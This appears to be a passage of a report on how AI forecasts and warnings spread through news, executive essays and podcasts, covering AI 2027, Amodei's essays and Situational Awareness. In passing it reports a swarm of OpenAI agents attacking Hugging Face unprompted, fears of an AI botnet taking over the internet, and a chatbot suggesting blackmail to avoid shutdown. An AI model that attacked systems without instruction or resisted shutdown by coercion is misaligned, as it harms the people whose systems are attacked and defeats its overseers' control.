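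The conditions attached to the forecasts also changed. Lifland and colleagues admitted in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had never been very clear about whether they were forecasting what would happen or how fast AI could develop if nobody intervened. Their supplementary materials implied that they were forecasting what would happen, but some of the group had been assuming no intervention. From August on, all their forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically feasible.

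Kokotajlo didn't mention this condition in his five-minute opening statement to the senators. He urged the government to slow the companies down by having them use less of their computing power for AI research. If Congress had followed his advice and automation had then arrived in 2032, newspapers could have reported that he was wrong, even though he had forecast what would happen without a slowdown.

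The press seems to have paid much more attention to the longer dates than to the shorter ones. In January, five well-known newspapers and magazines covered the story, and news sites in at least four other languages retold it. Small specialist sites covered the April revision, for example AI Productivity in *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) and gentic.news in *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*. A fair comparison would need a count of all the coverage in both months.

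The headlines also differed in content. The January ones were about the end of humanity, while the April ones were about forecasts and AGI. If editors had treated both revisions alike, at least one April headline might have reported that an expert now expected the end of humanity 18 months earlier.

The size of the change can't explain the difference in coverage, because Kokotajlo's April revision was bigger than his December one. The January story, in which a famous doomsayer backed down, was ironic and easy to tell, and it suited readers who had never believed him. The December update also came with a new model and website, while the April one was a routine quarterly blog post. Some editors may also have felt that they had covered Kokotajlo's forecasts recently enough.

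### What Chinese retellings left out

Chinese-language coverage of AI 2027 left out different things. Researchers examined nine articles, videos and discussions, most of them from the first few days after publication. The most prominent article appeared less than a day after the launch and ran on two big platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its headline, in translation, began "Doomsday Timeline is Here!" and continued with the claim that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn humans into "NPCs", the background characters in video games.

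The article included a month-by-month timeline of the scenario but removed everything about China. Someone uploaded a subtitled 46-minute version of Kokotajlo and Alexander's three-hour interview with Dwarkesh Patel that left out the parts about the race with China and about AI systems with the wrong goals. A long blog post covered the race but left out the slowdown ending.

A reader who doesn't know about the race learns that AI takes over in the scenario but not why nobody stops it, so the takeover looks inevitable.

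It isn't clear who made the cuts. People in China could open the original website without special software, so the government hadn't blocked it. The researchers suspected that writers had censored themselves, but editors or officials could also have been responsible. Several of the pieces gave the scenario's length as 76 pages when it has 71, so their writers probably copied from one another.

The researchers found only one full Chinese translation, made with Google's AI model Gemini, and it had 105 views. A discussion of the scenario on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had 155,480 views. Many commenters there seemed to know the English original, and a common complaint was that it portrayed China as the villain. The most faithful short retelling presented the scenario as science fiction, which may have let its author mention China more freely. It had 24 views two weeks after the launch.

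### Where the distortion enters

Exaggeration in science news may begin before a study reaches the journalists who often get the blame. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the studies they described and the 668 news stories that resulted, looking for claims that went further than the studies did.

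| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it if the press release did | News stories that contained it if the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but far more often they repeated exaggeration from the universities' press releases. This doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because an exciting study may lead both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But the universities had approved the press releases and could have made them more accurate. They would probably have lost little coverage, since Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more of it.

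In the case of AI 2027, the authors and journalists both helped turn the scenario into a flat prediction. The authors put the year in the title, and their website displayed Lifland's figures under a project known mainly for Kokotajlo. Journalists added the certainty, and Inc's writer added the apocalypse in April. We can't use Sumner's percentages to estimate how often to expect such errors, because a university press release about a health study differs from a story that its authors spent months making vivid.

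A misleading headline can affect even people who read the article. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people articles whose headlines either matched the main point or stressed a minor one. One article reported that burglaries had risen very slightly in the past year but fallen by 10% over a decade, and some participants saw a headline about the rise. Misleading headlines made people worse at remembering the content of factual articles. With opinion pieces, they also led people to draw worse conclusions. Ecker and colleagues argue that a headline influences how people interpret the article, and that readers struggle to correct their first impression.

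A reader who reached the Guardian's sixth paragraph may therefore still have remembered the story as saying that an apocalypse had been postponed. Many people don't read that far. If people treated the Guardian story like the links in the Facebook study described earlier, only about one in four shares came from someone who could have seen the caveats.

An article of ordinary length can cover a scenario carefully. The Austrian magazine Industriemagazin called AI 2027 a "dark scenario" in its headline, described both endings and explained that 2027 had been the most likely year, while the authors' medians were later. Its writer had evidently seen the clarification of November 2025. That clarification had been online for about six weeks when the January articles came out, but it didn't prevent the errors in them.

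### Did the title invite the error?

Some readers who take AI risk seriously blame the authors. One wrote that the title sacrificed credibility for short-term attention, and that the credibility would be lost when 2027 arrived. Another argued that the title should be the best possible summary because it's the only part many people will remember, and suggested renaming the scenario something like "If AI was 2027".

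Kokotajlo replied that the title hadn't been his first choice and that the team would probably have changed it if anyone had objected strongly before the launch. But his favourite, "What 2027 Looks Like", also contained the year. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. The team worried about the misunderstanding but thought renaming the scenario would be a lot of trouble just to repeat something they had said from the start. Others defended the title because it was short and described the plot accurately, and they doubted that the alternatives would have attracted as much attention.

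On AXRP, Lifland accepted part of the criticism. He said the name had contributed to people focusing on when AGI would arrive, more than the team had expected. He still thought the effect was good overall, because many people realised that AGI could arrive soon, which the authors had wanted to convey. Some, however, fixated on 2027 or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median estimate.

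The authors deserve much of the blame for the focus on one year. They chose the title, and they admitted in a January post that they hadn't reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. A footnote can't offset a number that appears every time someone mentions the scenario. But a year in a title doesn't require anyone to write that the world will end that April, and journalists who covered the scenario could have checked its second ending in a few minutes.

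The team has kept putting years in its titles. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation that it introduced on the AI Futures Project blog as "the least bad plan we currently know of". Someone who saw only the titles of *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could conclude that the team had pushed its forecast back by 13 years. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave their update the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which left out the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

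## Essays by the heads of AI companies

Most essays by the heads of AI companies have no plot, unlike AI 2027 and Citrini's memo, and some are so long that few people are likely to finish them. Journalists and politicians still respond to them within hours, mainly because of who wrote them.

### Why company heads get an audience

On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers of AI. An unknown author would have struggled to get an editor to read an essay that long, but Amodei had shared his with Axios in advance, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a "warning to the world" the day it came out. The next day Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026) called it a must-read in Fortune. Amodei also discussed it on NBC News, according to Stellar Moments' *Dario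 Amodei on AI's Adolescence* (2026).

Company heads can also put their case to powerful people directly. In March 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank with many current and former officials among its members. The event was part of a series for leading chief executives, according to the council's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), so he couldn't have been invited for his writing alone.

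Readers also assume that company heads know things outsiders don't. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a harsh critic of Amodei, conceded in September 2026, "I don't see what you see in the lab". Amodei's access to the lab is a good reason to listen to him about unreleased models, but a weaker reason to trust him on unemployment or on what China will do, because nobody can observe those in a lab.

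Investors can't ignore an essay even if they think it is nonsense, because a company head's vision partly determines how the company spends its money. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, so if he believes that superintelligence is close, Meta will probably spend tens of billions of dollars trying to build it.

Warnings from less senior employees can also get attention. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed his resignation among the reasons lawmakers were under pressure to act. He had far less authority than Amodei, but he too had worked inside a leading company.

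### Three optimistic essays

Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. Its central claim is that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He explained in "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) that he had wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for. His website shows no visitor numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many people read the 2024 essay.

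Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published "The Gentle Singularity" on his blog in June 2025. He claimed the takeoff towards superintelligence had already begun, but daily life would change less abruptly than people imagined. He expected AI systems to produce novel insights in 2026 and robots to do useful work in the physical world in 2027. Several news sites focused instead on a side remark that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, or what an oven uses in a little over a second. Journalists could compare that figure with other estimates, which they couldn't do with a claim about takeoff.

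Zuckerberg's "Personal Superintelligence", from July 2025, is only about 600 words long. He claimed that superintelligence was in sight and argued that companies should give it to individuals to pursue their own goals, rather than use it centrally to automate all valuable work. He posted it on the day Meta announced its quarterly results, when investors and financial journalists were already watching. Meta's shares rose about 11% the next day, but the company had also reported better sales than analysts expected, so the rise isn't evidence that the essay had an effect.

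### A number about office jobs

Amodei's best-known claim is probably one he made in a May 2025 interview with Axios, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

Shumer repeated Amodei's figure for job losses, half of entry-level office jobs, in a February 2026 essay that got about 80 million views on X. He wrote that Amodei had predicted these losses, but Amodei had said only that they could happen. A summary of Amodei's own January 2026 essay got 3 million views on X, according to *On The Adolescence of Technology* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI. Views don't show how many people read either post, but people can repeat the figure without having read anything by Amodei.

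Amodei's warnings that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% don't fit together easily. Unemployment in the United States was about 4% at the time. If half of entry-level office jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would reach 10% only if those jobs made up 12% of the workforce, and 20% only if they made up 32%. Amodei may also have had losses among more experienced workers in mind, in which case the unemployment figure is the more alarming part of his warning.

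### "The Adolescence of Technology"

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from his 2024 essay, and worried about five things:

1. The AI systems might have hostile goals of their own.
2. Terrorists might use them to cause mass destruction.
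3. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
4. They might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth even if they were peaceful.
5. Change might come so fast that it destabilised societies in other ways.

He thought AI this powerful could be one or two years away but might take much longer. He also thought humanity had good odds of overcoming the risks.

Amodei criticised the "sensationalistic" voices of 2023 and 2024 and called for a sober, factual discussion, but he also hoped to "jolt people awake", and these aims are hard to combine. He wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. The opening of Axios's article described an imminent "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people acted quickly. It kept his qualification that people could still prevent the damage but omitted his doubts about whether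 AI would advance so fast. Quartz counted 12 uses of the "country of geniuses" image, which is short enough for news reports to repeat intact.

People more worried about AI than Amodei also objected. He had criticised "doomerism", by which he partly meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Mowshowitz considered the term a slur that let Amodei dismiss more pessimistic people without answering their arguments.

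### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on companies to slow the rate at which they improve AI. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had already backed the same cause in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

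He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei's rivals responded the same weekend. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI, as the Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported. The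 most prominent dissenter was Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, might sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

Several lawmakers thought Amodei had asked for too little. Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, and asked Amodei for his own estimate of the probability of doom. Representative Ted Lieu asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off. Both replied the day the essay appeared, according to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders called the leaders' agreement "a start" and urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty to pause AI, according to NDTV's *"Pause AI": US Senator To Trump, Xi* (2026).

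Republican leaders were hostile to the proposal. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed regulation would lose the race to China. By Monday 14 September, Trump had pushed back three times in three days (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also phoned Huang live on stage at a conference and called the danger a "hoax" (Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). In China, the state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance (Alberto Romero, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

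Amodei had the same job when he wrote his January essay, so his position can't explain why his September essay provoked so much more reaction. The September essay was less than a fifth as long, and in it Amodei asked rivals and governments for something specific, which made it awkward for them to stay silent. Romero also points to timing, because Coxon's resignation and a series of AI hacks had already worried the public. Amodei had complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that politics moved too slowly for AI, but that was before the attack on Hugging Face.

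### The argument that it is marketing

Critics often call such essays advertising. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. The general argument has four steps:

1. Company heads make money if people believe that powerful AI is close.
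2. Warnings spread this belief as well as promises do, because a machine that could take over the internet must be powerful.
3. Journalists rarely check the claims, so exaggerating costs little.
4. Readers should therefore treat the essays as marketing.

The heads of AI companies have a financial interest in the scenarios they describe. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output. A market that large is plausible only if AI can do a large share of the world's paid work.

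It is less clear that alarm is good for business. On the Monday after the September essay, share prices slipped because a slowdown could reduce demand for chips and building materials, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Anthropic's shares weren't yet on the market, so this doesn't show how its investors felt. The ideal message for an AI company would presumably be that AI is immensely powerful but a careful developer can control it, which is close to Amodei's position in January. But a sincere head of an AI company would probably believe the same thing, since otherwise he would struggle to justify his job.

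Journalists repeat some claims unchecked. AP quoted Amodei's worry about the internet and then gave the reactions of Altman and several politicians, but not of any computer-security expert. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the Hugging Face incident as a joint project between the two companies that went wrong, when one company's agents had attacked the other. These are only two examples, and a proper test would count how many articles sought an independent assessment.

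Even if all of this is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a belief can be true even when a company profits from it. Measles is dangerous, for example, and companies that make measles vaccines profit when people believe that it is.

The critics also disagree about what Amodei stands to gain. Sacks suspected *regulatory capture*, in which established companies obtain rules that hold back newer rivals. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that AI companies might want a slowdown because they were spending money so quickly. Sacks also thought the companies feared being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. That motive gives the warnings some support, because a company has little reason to fear lawsuits over a danger it has made up.

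### Regulation, old beliefs and costly actions

Defenders of the company heads reply that an industry doesn't normally ask for rules that could hurt it. Trump made the same point but took it as a reason for suspicion, asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance likewise told reporters that the request for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

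Regulation was a real risk to the companies. One bill before Congress, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reported. But asking for regulation carried little risk when the president opposed it and the House had one week left before its election break. Amodei also wanted the government to exempt AI companies from some antitrust rules so they could agree on limits, an exemption that companies in many industries would welcome.

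Another reply is that some of these people held their views before they had anything to sell. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and OpenAI launched that December. This is good evidence that they didn't invent the danger to promote their companies, but it doesn't explain when or how strongly they stress it now. The reply also doesn't apply to Zuckerberg, who had run Meta for two decades before he wrote about superintelligence.

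Some warnings came with costly action. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) called the pause expensive and admirable. But she added that OpenAI then released Astra even though outside testers couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI's rules let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Altman also told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

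Anthropic's commitment in September required less of the company. Infobae observed that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis almost point by point but promised only to let outsiders watch, not to slow down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes, at second hand, Anthropic's explanation that a pause by one company would change who was in front without bringing about the wider public deliberation that was missing. That may well be true, but a company that only wanted to keep its lead would give the same explanation.

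Amodei claimed in his November follow-up that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought Anthropic had done this on some occasions but not on others.

### Telling sincerity from self-interest

An action is good evidence of sincerity only if a cynical person would be much less likely to take it than a sincere one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company head believes his own warnings. She thinks that 60% of sincere heads and 40% of cynical ones would let in outside evaluators, since this is fairly cheap and makes the company look good. If he does it, her estimate rises only to 60%. She also thinks that 30% of sincere heads but only 3% of cynical ones would permanently withhold a very profitable model. If he does that instead, her estimate rises from 50%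 to 91%. If he doesn't, it falls only to 42%, because most sincere heads wouldn't do it either.

Safety measures can also benefit the company that adopts them. Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to mention this to the companies they turn down. He was explaining how good practices spread. But because a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire, a cynical company might adopt some of the same practices.

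Private records would be more informative than public gestures. If a company head's messages to colleagues or investors were far more relaxed about AI risk than his essays, that would be strong evidence against his sincerity. It would also help to know whether he kept issuing warnings when they hurt him. Amodei has done this to some extent. His company was already on bad terms with the Trump administration, which had temporarily banned one of its advanced models, and his September essay drew a public attack from the president.

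People without an AI product to sell have made stronger claims than Amodei. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the November essay a step in the right direction but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Nonprofits like his have their own reasons to want attention, but they don't have a stock-market listing to promote. People can therefore believe that AI is dangerous without a financial motive, though one might help explain why Amodei thinks that companies like his can make the risks very small.

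Sincerity and self-interest can also have the same source. People who expected AI to become extremely powerful had more reason than others to start AI companies, which helps explain why many of those who profit from the belief held it first. Once they own shares worth billions, they have less reason to question it. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the idea that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position and thought Amodei felt a genuine duty to describe what he saw coming. Karpf was willing to accept that the concern was genuine but didn't think Amodei should be the one to set the pace.

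## Podcasts, newsletters and YouTube channels

Company heads can get news coverage for almost anything they write about AI. Most other people with a long argument need a podcast host or newsletter writer to give them space to make it. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two of AI 2027's authors on his podcast for three hours, or about 27,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace, while a newspaper might have quoted them for a few paragraphs.

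In 2025 Americans spent 40% of the time they listened to speech on podcasts and 39% on talk radio, according to Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio*. Only about 15% of Americans use a news podcast each week, compared with 11% of Norwegians and 7% of Britons, according to figures from the annual Digital News Report survey in the Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting*. Fewer than 2% of people call podcasts their main source of news. News podcast users tend to be younger, better educated and more interested in news than other people online, so a podcast guest mostly reaches people who already follow current affairs.

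### Hours with a trusted host

Regular users told the Reuters Institute that they value podcasts for depth and for opinions to add to facts they have mostly read elsewhere. Many also feel close to the hosts, and seeing them on video can strengthen this. The institute spoke to only 50 users, so its research is better at explaining why people listen than at showing how common each reason is. It also didn't test whether listeners' trust in a host extends to the guests, though a host who spends hours taking a guest seriously is at least mildly recommending them.

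A long interview usually gets less checking than a news report. An editor can hold an article until someone verifies a claim, but a host hears the claim for the first time during the recording and has a few seconds to respond. Hosts may also know their guests well. Patel introduced Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of his best-known guests, as a friend.

Long interviews give speakers time to discuss their doubts. On AXRP, for example, Lifland explained how unlikely he had thought parts of AI 2027's plot were. Such detail rarely fits in a news story, and even less often in a short clip. A one-minute clip contains about 0.4% of a four-hour interview, and whoever cuts it has good reason to pick the most startling minute.

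Shows publish clips because many people discover shows through them. A New York Times executive told the Reuters Institute that people share video clips on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and that she thinks this brings in a new and bigger audience. The German weekly Die Zeit uses video mainly to attract people to its audio shows. Someone who sees an alarming clip can listen to the whole conversation, including the caveats, but many will see only the clip.

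Small cuts to an interview can change its meaning a lot. Aschenbrenner told Patel, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." A clip captioned "AGI investors will make 100x" would leave out both the "if" and the "maybe". The shortened Chinese version of Patel's AI 2027 interview left out even more, including the race that drives the plot.

A title can have a similar effect without any cuts. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk called Species, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and says the video then got 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). He didn't test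 the two titles side by side, so other factors may have contributed to the increase.

### Mass audiences and small ones

Joe Rogan's podcast and *The Diary of a CEO*, hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, are interview shows that cover AI among many other subjects. The Reuters Institute puts Rogan's audience in the millions. In 2025, both hosts interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity. Their listeners include many people who would never look for a forecast about AI.

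*Hard Fork* and Ross Douthat's *Interesting Times* both belong to the New York Times, so they combine a personal style with a newspaper's standing. Several media appearances of a scenario may also be the work of only a few people. For example, Kevin Roose wrote the newspaper's column about AI 2027 and co-hosts *Hard Fork*, which then interviewed Kokotajlo.

Patel's podcast and Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, have a narrower audience that includes many people who work in AI. Some of the people who watched Patel's AI 2027 interview build the systems it discussed, though its 166,000 early views would be low for a celebrity interview on YouTube.

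Two newsletters are more specialised still. Import AI, by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarises new research and often ends with a short piece of science fiction. Transformer covers AI politics. One July 2026 issue, *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, opened with items on a data centre moratorium in New York and three bills to control chip exports. Few people outside politics or the industry need to know that, but a legislator's aide might. A writer who reaches the few aides drafting a bill may have more effect on it than one who reaches a million people with no say in it.

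It is hard to confirm who follows podcasts, newsletters and YouTube channels. YouTube displays view counts, but podcast downloads and newsletter subscriptions are public only if the publisher releases them, and even then the totals don't show who is in the audience. Subscriber numbers also overstate newsletter readership. Pew Research Center's *Email Newsletters as a Source of News* reports that three in ten American adults get news from email newsletters at least sometimes, and that most of this group say they don't read most of the newsletters they receive.

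### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" reached investors and officials. OpenAI had fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He said he had only shared a planning document with three outside researchers, and the real reason was a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

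Two months later he published the 165-page essay on his own website. He argued that AI had improved predictably as companies used more computing power and data, and that continuing the trend would soon lead to AGI and then superintelligence. He wanted the United States to protect its AI companies' secrets and stay ahead of China, and he expected the government to take over the most advanced work. He claimed that only a few hundred people could see what was coming, and compared them to those who had understood early in 2020 how fast Covid would spread. Shumer used the same comparison in 2026.

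The essay came out alongside a four-hour interview on Patel's podcast and a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, that would invest on the assumption that Aschenbrenner was right. According to a profile in Fortune (2025), the essay and the fund reinforced each other. Investors could learn from the essay what he would do with their money, and could see from the fund that he was willing to risk his own. Listeners to the interview could also judge him as a person. He talked about his dismissal, the collapse of an earlier employer, a charity set up by the cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, and how much money investors could make.

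Technology founders, investors, policymakers and national security officials shared the essay. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media, which probably introduced it to many people who had never heard of Patel. She had advised her father in the White House during his first term but held no government post in 2024, so her praise was not evidence that the government had adopted the essay's ideas.

Insiders didn't think the ideas were new. An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken common wisdom in the leading AI companies and packaged it well. Most long essays about AI strategy circulate briefly on specialist forums and then disappear. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, first thought "Oh man, another one". After reading the essay, he felt that a general or national security official would read this one and decide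 it required action.

By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. Aschenbrenner's opinion had started to affect other investors. When share prices fell after the release of DeepSeek R1, one large technology fund reportedly kept its shares because an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) put the fund at $45 billion before what it called a "spectacular implosion" in late July 2026. Neither the gains nor the reported collapse shows whether the essay was right, because an investor can be right about AI and still lose money by borrowing too much or buying at the wrong time.

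The essay's effect on Washington is harder to establish. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison, but it was an obvious one, so the commission may not have got the idea from him. Officials who circulated the essay may already have wanted a tougher policy on China and valued the essay as a well-written argument for one.

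*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks the essay's claims that have dates attached, finds it more convincing on trends in computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected the government to treat AI as a matter of national security, but it has since loosened export controls on chips. If the essay influenced policy, officials seem to have accepted the race with China more readily than the restrictions that were supposed to come with it.

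Aaronson told Fortune he was worried that people who believe America should speed up AI at all costs will use Aschenbrenner's essay, even if Aschenbrenner doesn't believe that himself. Some AI safety researchers were angry because they felt Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a pitch to investors. Jacobin argues that technology companies now use fear of China to fend off regulation. The essay was therefore useful to people whose aims were quite different from those of the community it came from.

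### Is the attention bought?

A different complaint is that philanthropists have paid for much of the alarm about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has made this case in the most detail. In the podcast episode *Follow the Funding of AI Doom* (Howell and Jarvis, 2024), she discussed how some AI safety organisations, backed by hundreds of millions of dollars, use questionable surveys, messaging and influence over the media to spread fear. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* sets out her argument that two communities shape the debate about AI risk and that journalists should tell readers so. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the other is the rationalist community around forums such as LessWrong.

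Her best point is that alarming sources are weaker evidence when the same donor is behind them. A survey about AI risk, a YouTube video and a newspaper article look like three separate reasons to worry, even if one donor paid for the survey, the video and the journalist's training. They may still be some evidence of risk, because donors often fund people who already agreed with them.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, drew a much stronger conclusion from her work. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. But most of the money in such totals doesn't go to the media. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives a figure of $336 million for AI safety research from one funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit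 that campaigns on AI risk, says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on its digital media programme. That is $1.2 million a year, about 0.1% of the $1 billion Sacks cited. Other groups also pay for videos, so total spending on media is higher.

Sacks's theory also fits poorly with what people say they fear. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks human extinction lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships. The foundation has an interest in showing that the public needs more persuading. Still, if a billion dollars of extinction warnings had caused the distrust, extinction would probably rank higher.

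Much of the funding is publicly disclosed, and some channels give details. 80,000 Hours published what its AI in Context videos cost and how they performed. Doom Debates' *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, a funding appeal for an online debate show, reports more than $250,000 in viewer donations so far and about $5,000 a year in YouTube advertising revenue. The donations suggest demand among viewers, though a few rich ones could have given most of the money.

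Even when a grant is public, viewers of a particular video may not know about it. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for content creators, required them to devote 60% of their content during that time to AI's effects on society. The nonprofit ControlAI paid for a video on one of Hank Green's channels, which then recommended ControlAI to viewers. A critic at fromjason.xyz objected that this differs from ordinary sponsorship, in which a company supports a video the channel had chosen to make anyway. Asked about the payment, Green pointed to unsponsored interviews he had done with people of several views, including critics of AI hype. He said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. By paying for the video, ControlAI helped decide what his audience heard about, though it evidently didn't win his agreement.

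Conservative critics make similar accusations about journalism. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article on a partisan site, attacks the Tarbell fellowships, which place reporters in newsrooms, for getting a significant part of their money from Open Philanthropy. Tarbell also publishes the newsletter Transformer, whose July 2026 issue argued that Washington's "hysteria" over a new Chinese model might be unwarranted, so its writers don't play up every fear about AI. But a safety-minded funder can accept reassurance about China more easily than reassurance about extinction. A better test would be how often Tarbell's journalists report evidence against the risks their funders care about.

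The AI industry spends heavily on the opposite message. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported the launch of a $100 million political fund to support the industry, more than 80 times the Future of Life Institute's planned annual spending on digital media. Political funds mainly try to influence elections, however, so the two sums pay for different things. The industry is also divided. Transformer reported that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a fund on the other side.

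Critics of the AI industry think the influence runs the other way. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, whereas tobacco companies used to protect themselves by casting doubt on present ones. Sacks also thinks someone is manufacturing fear of AI, but he believes it hurts the industry rather than helping it.

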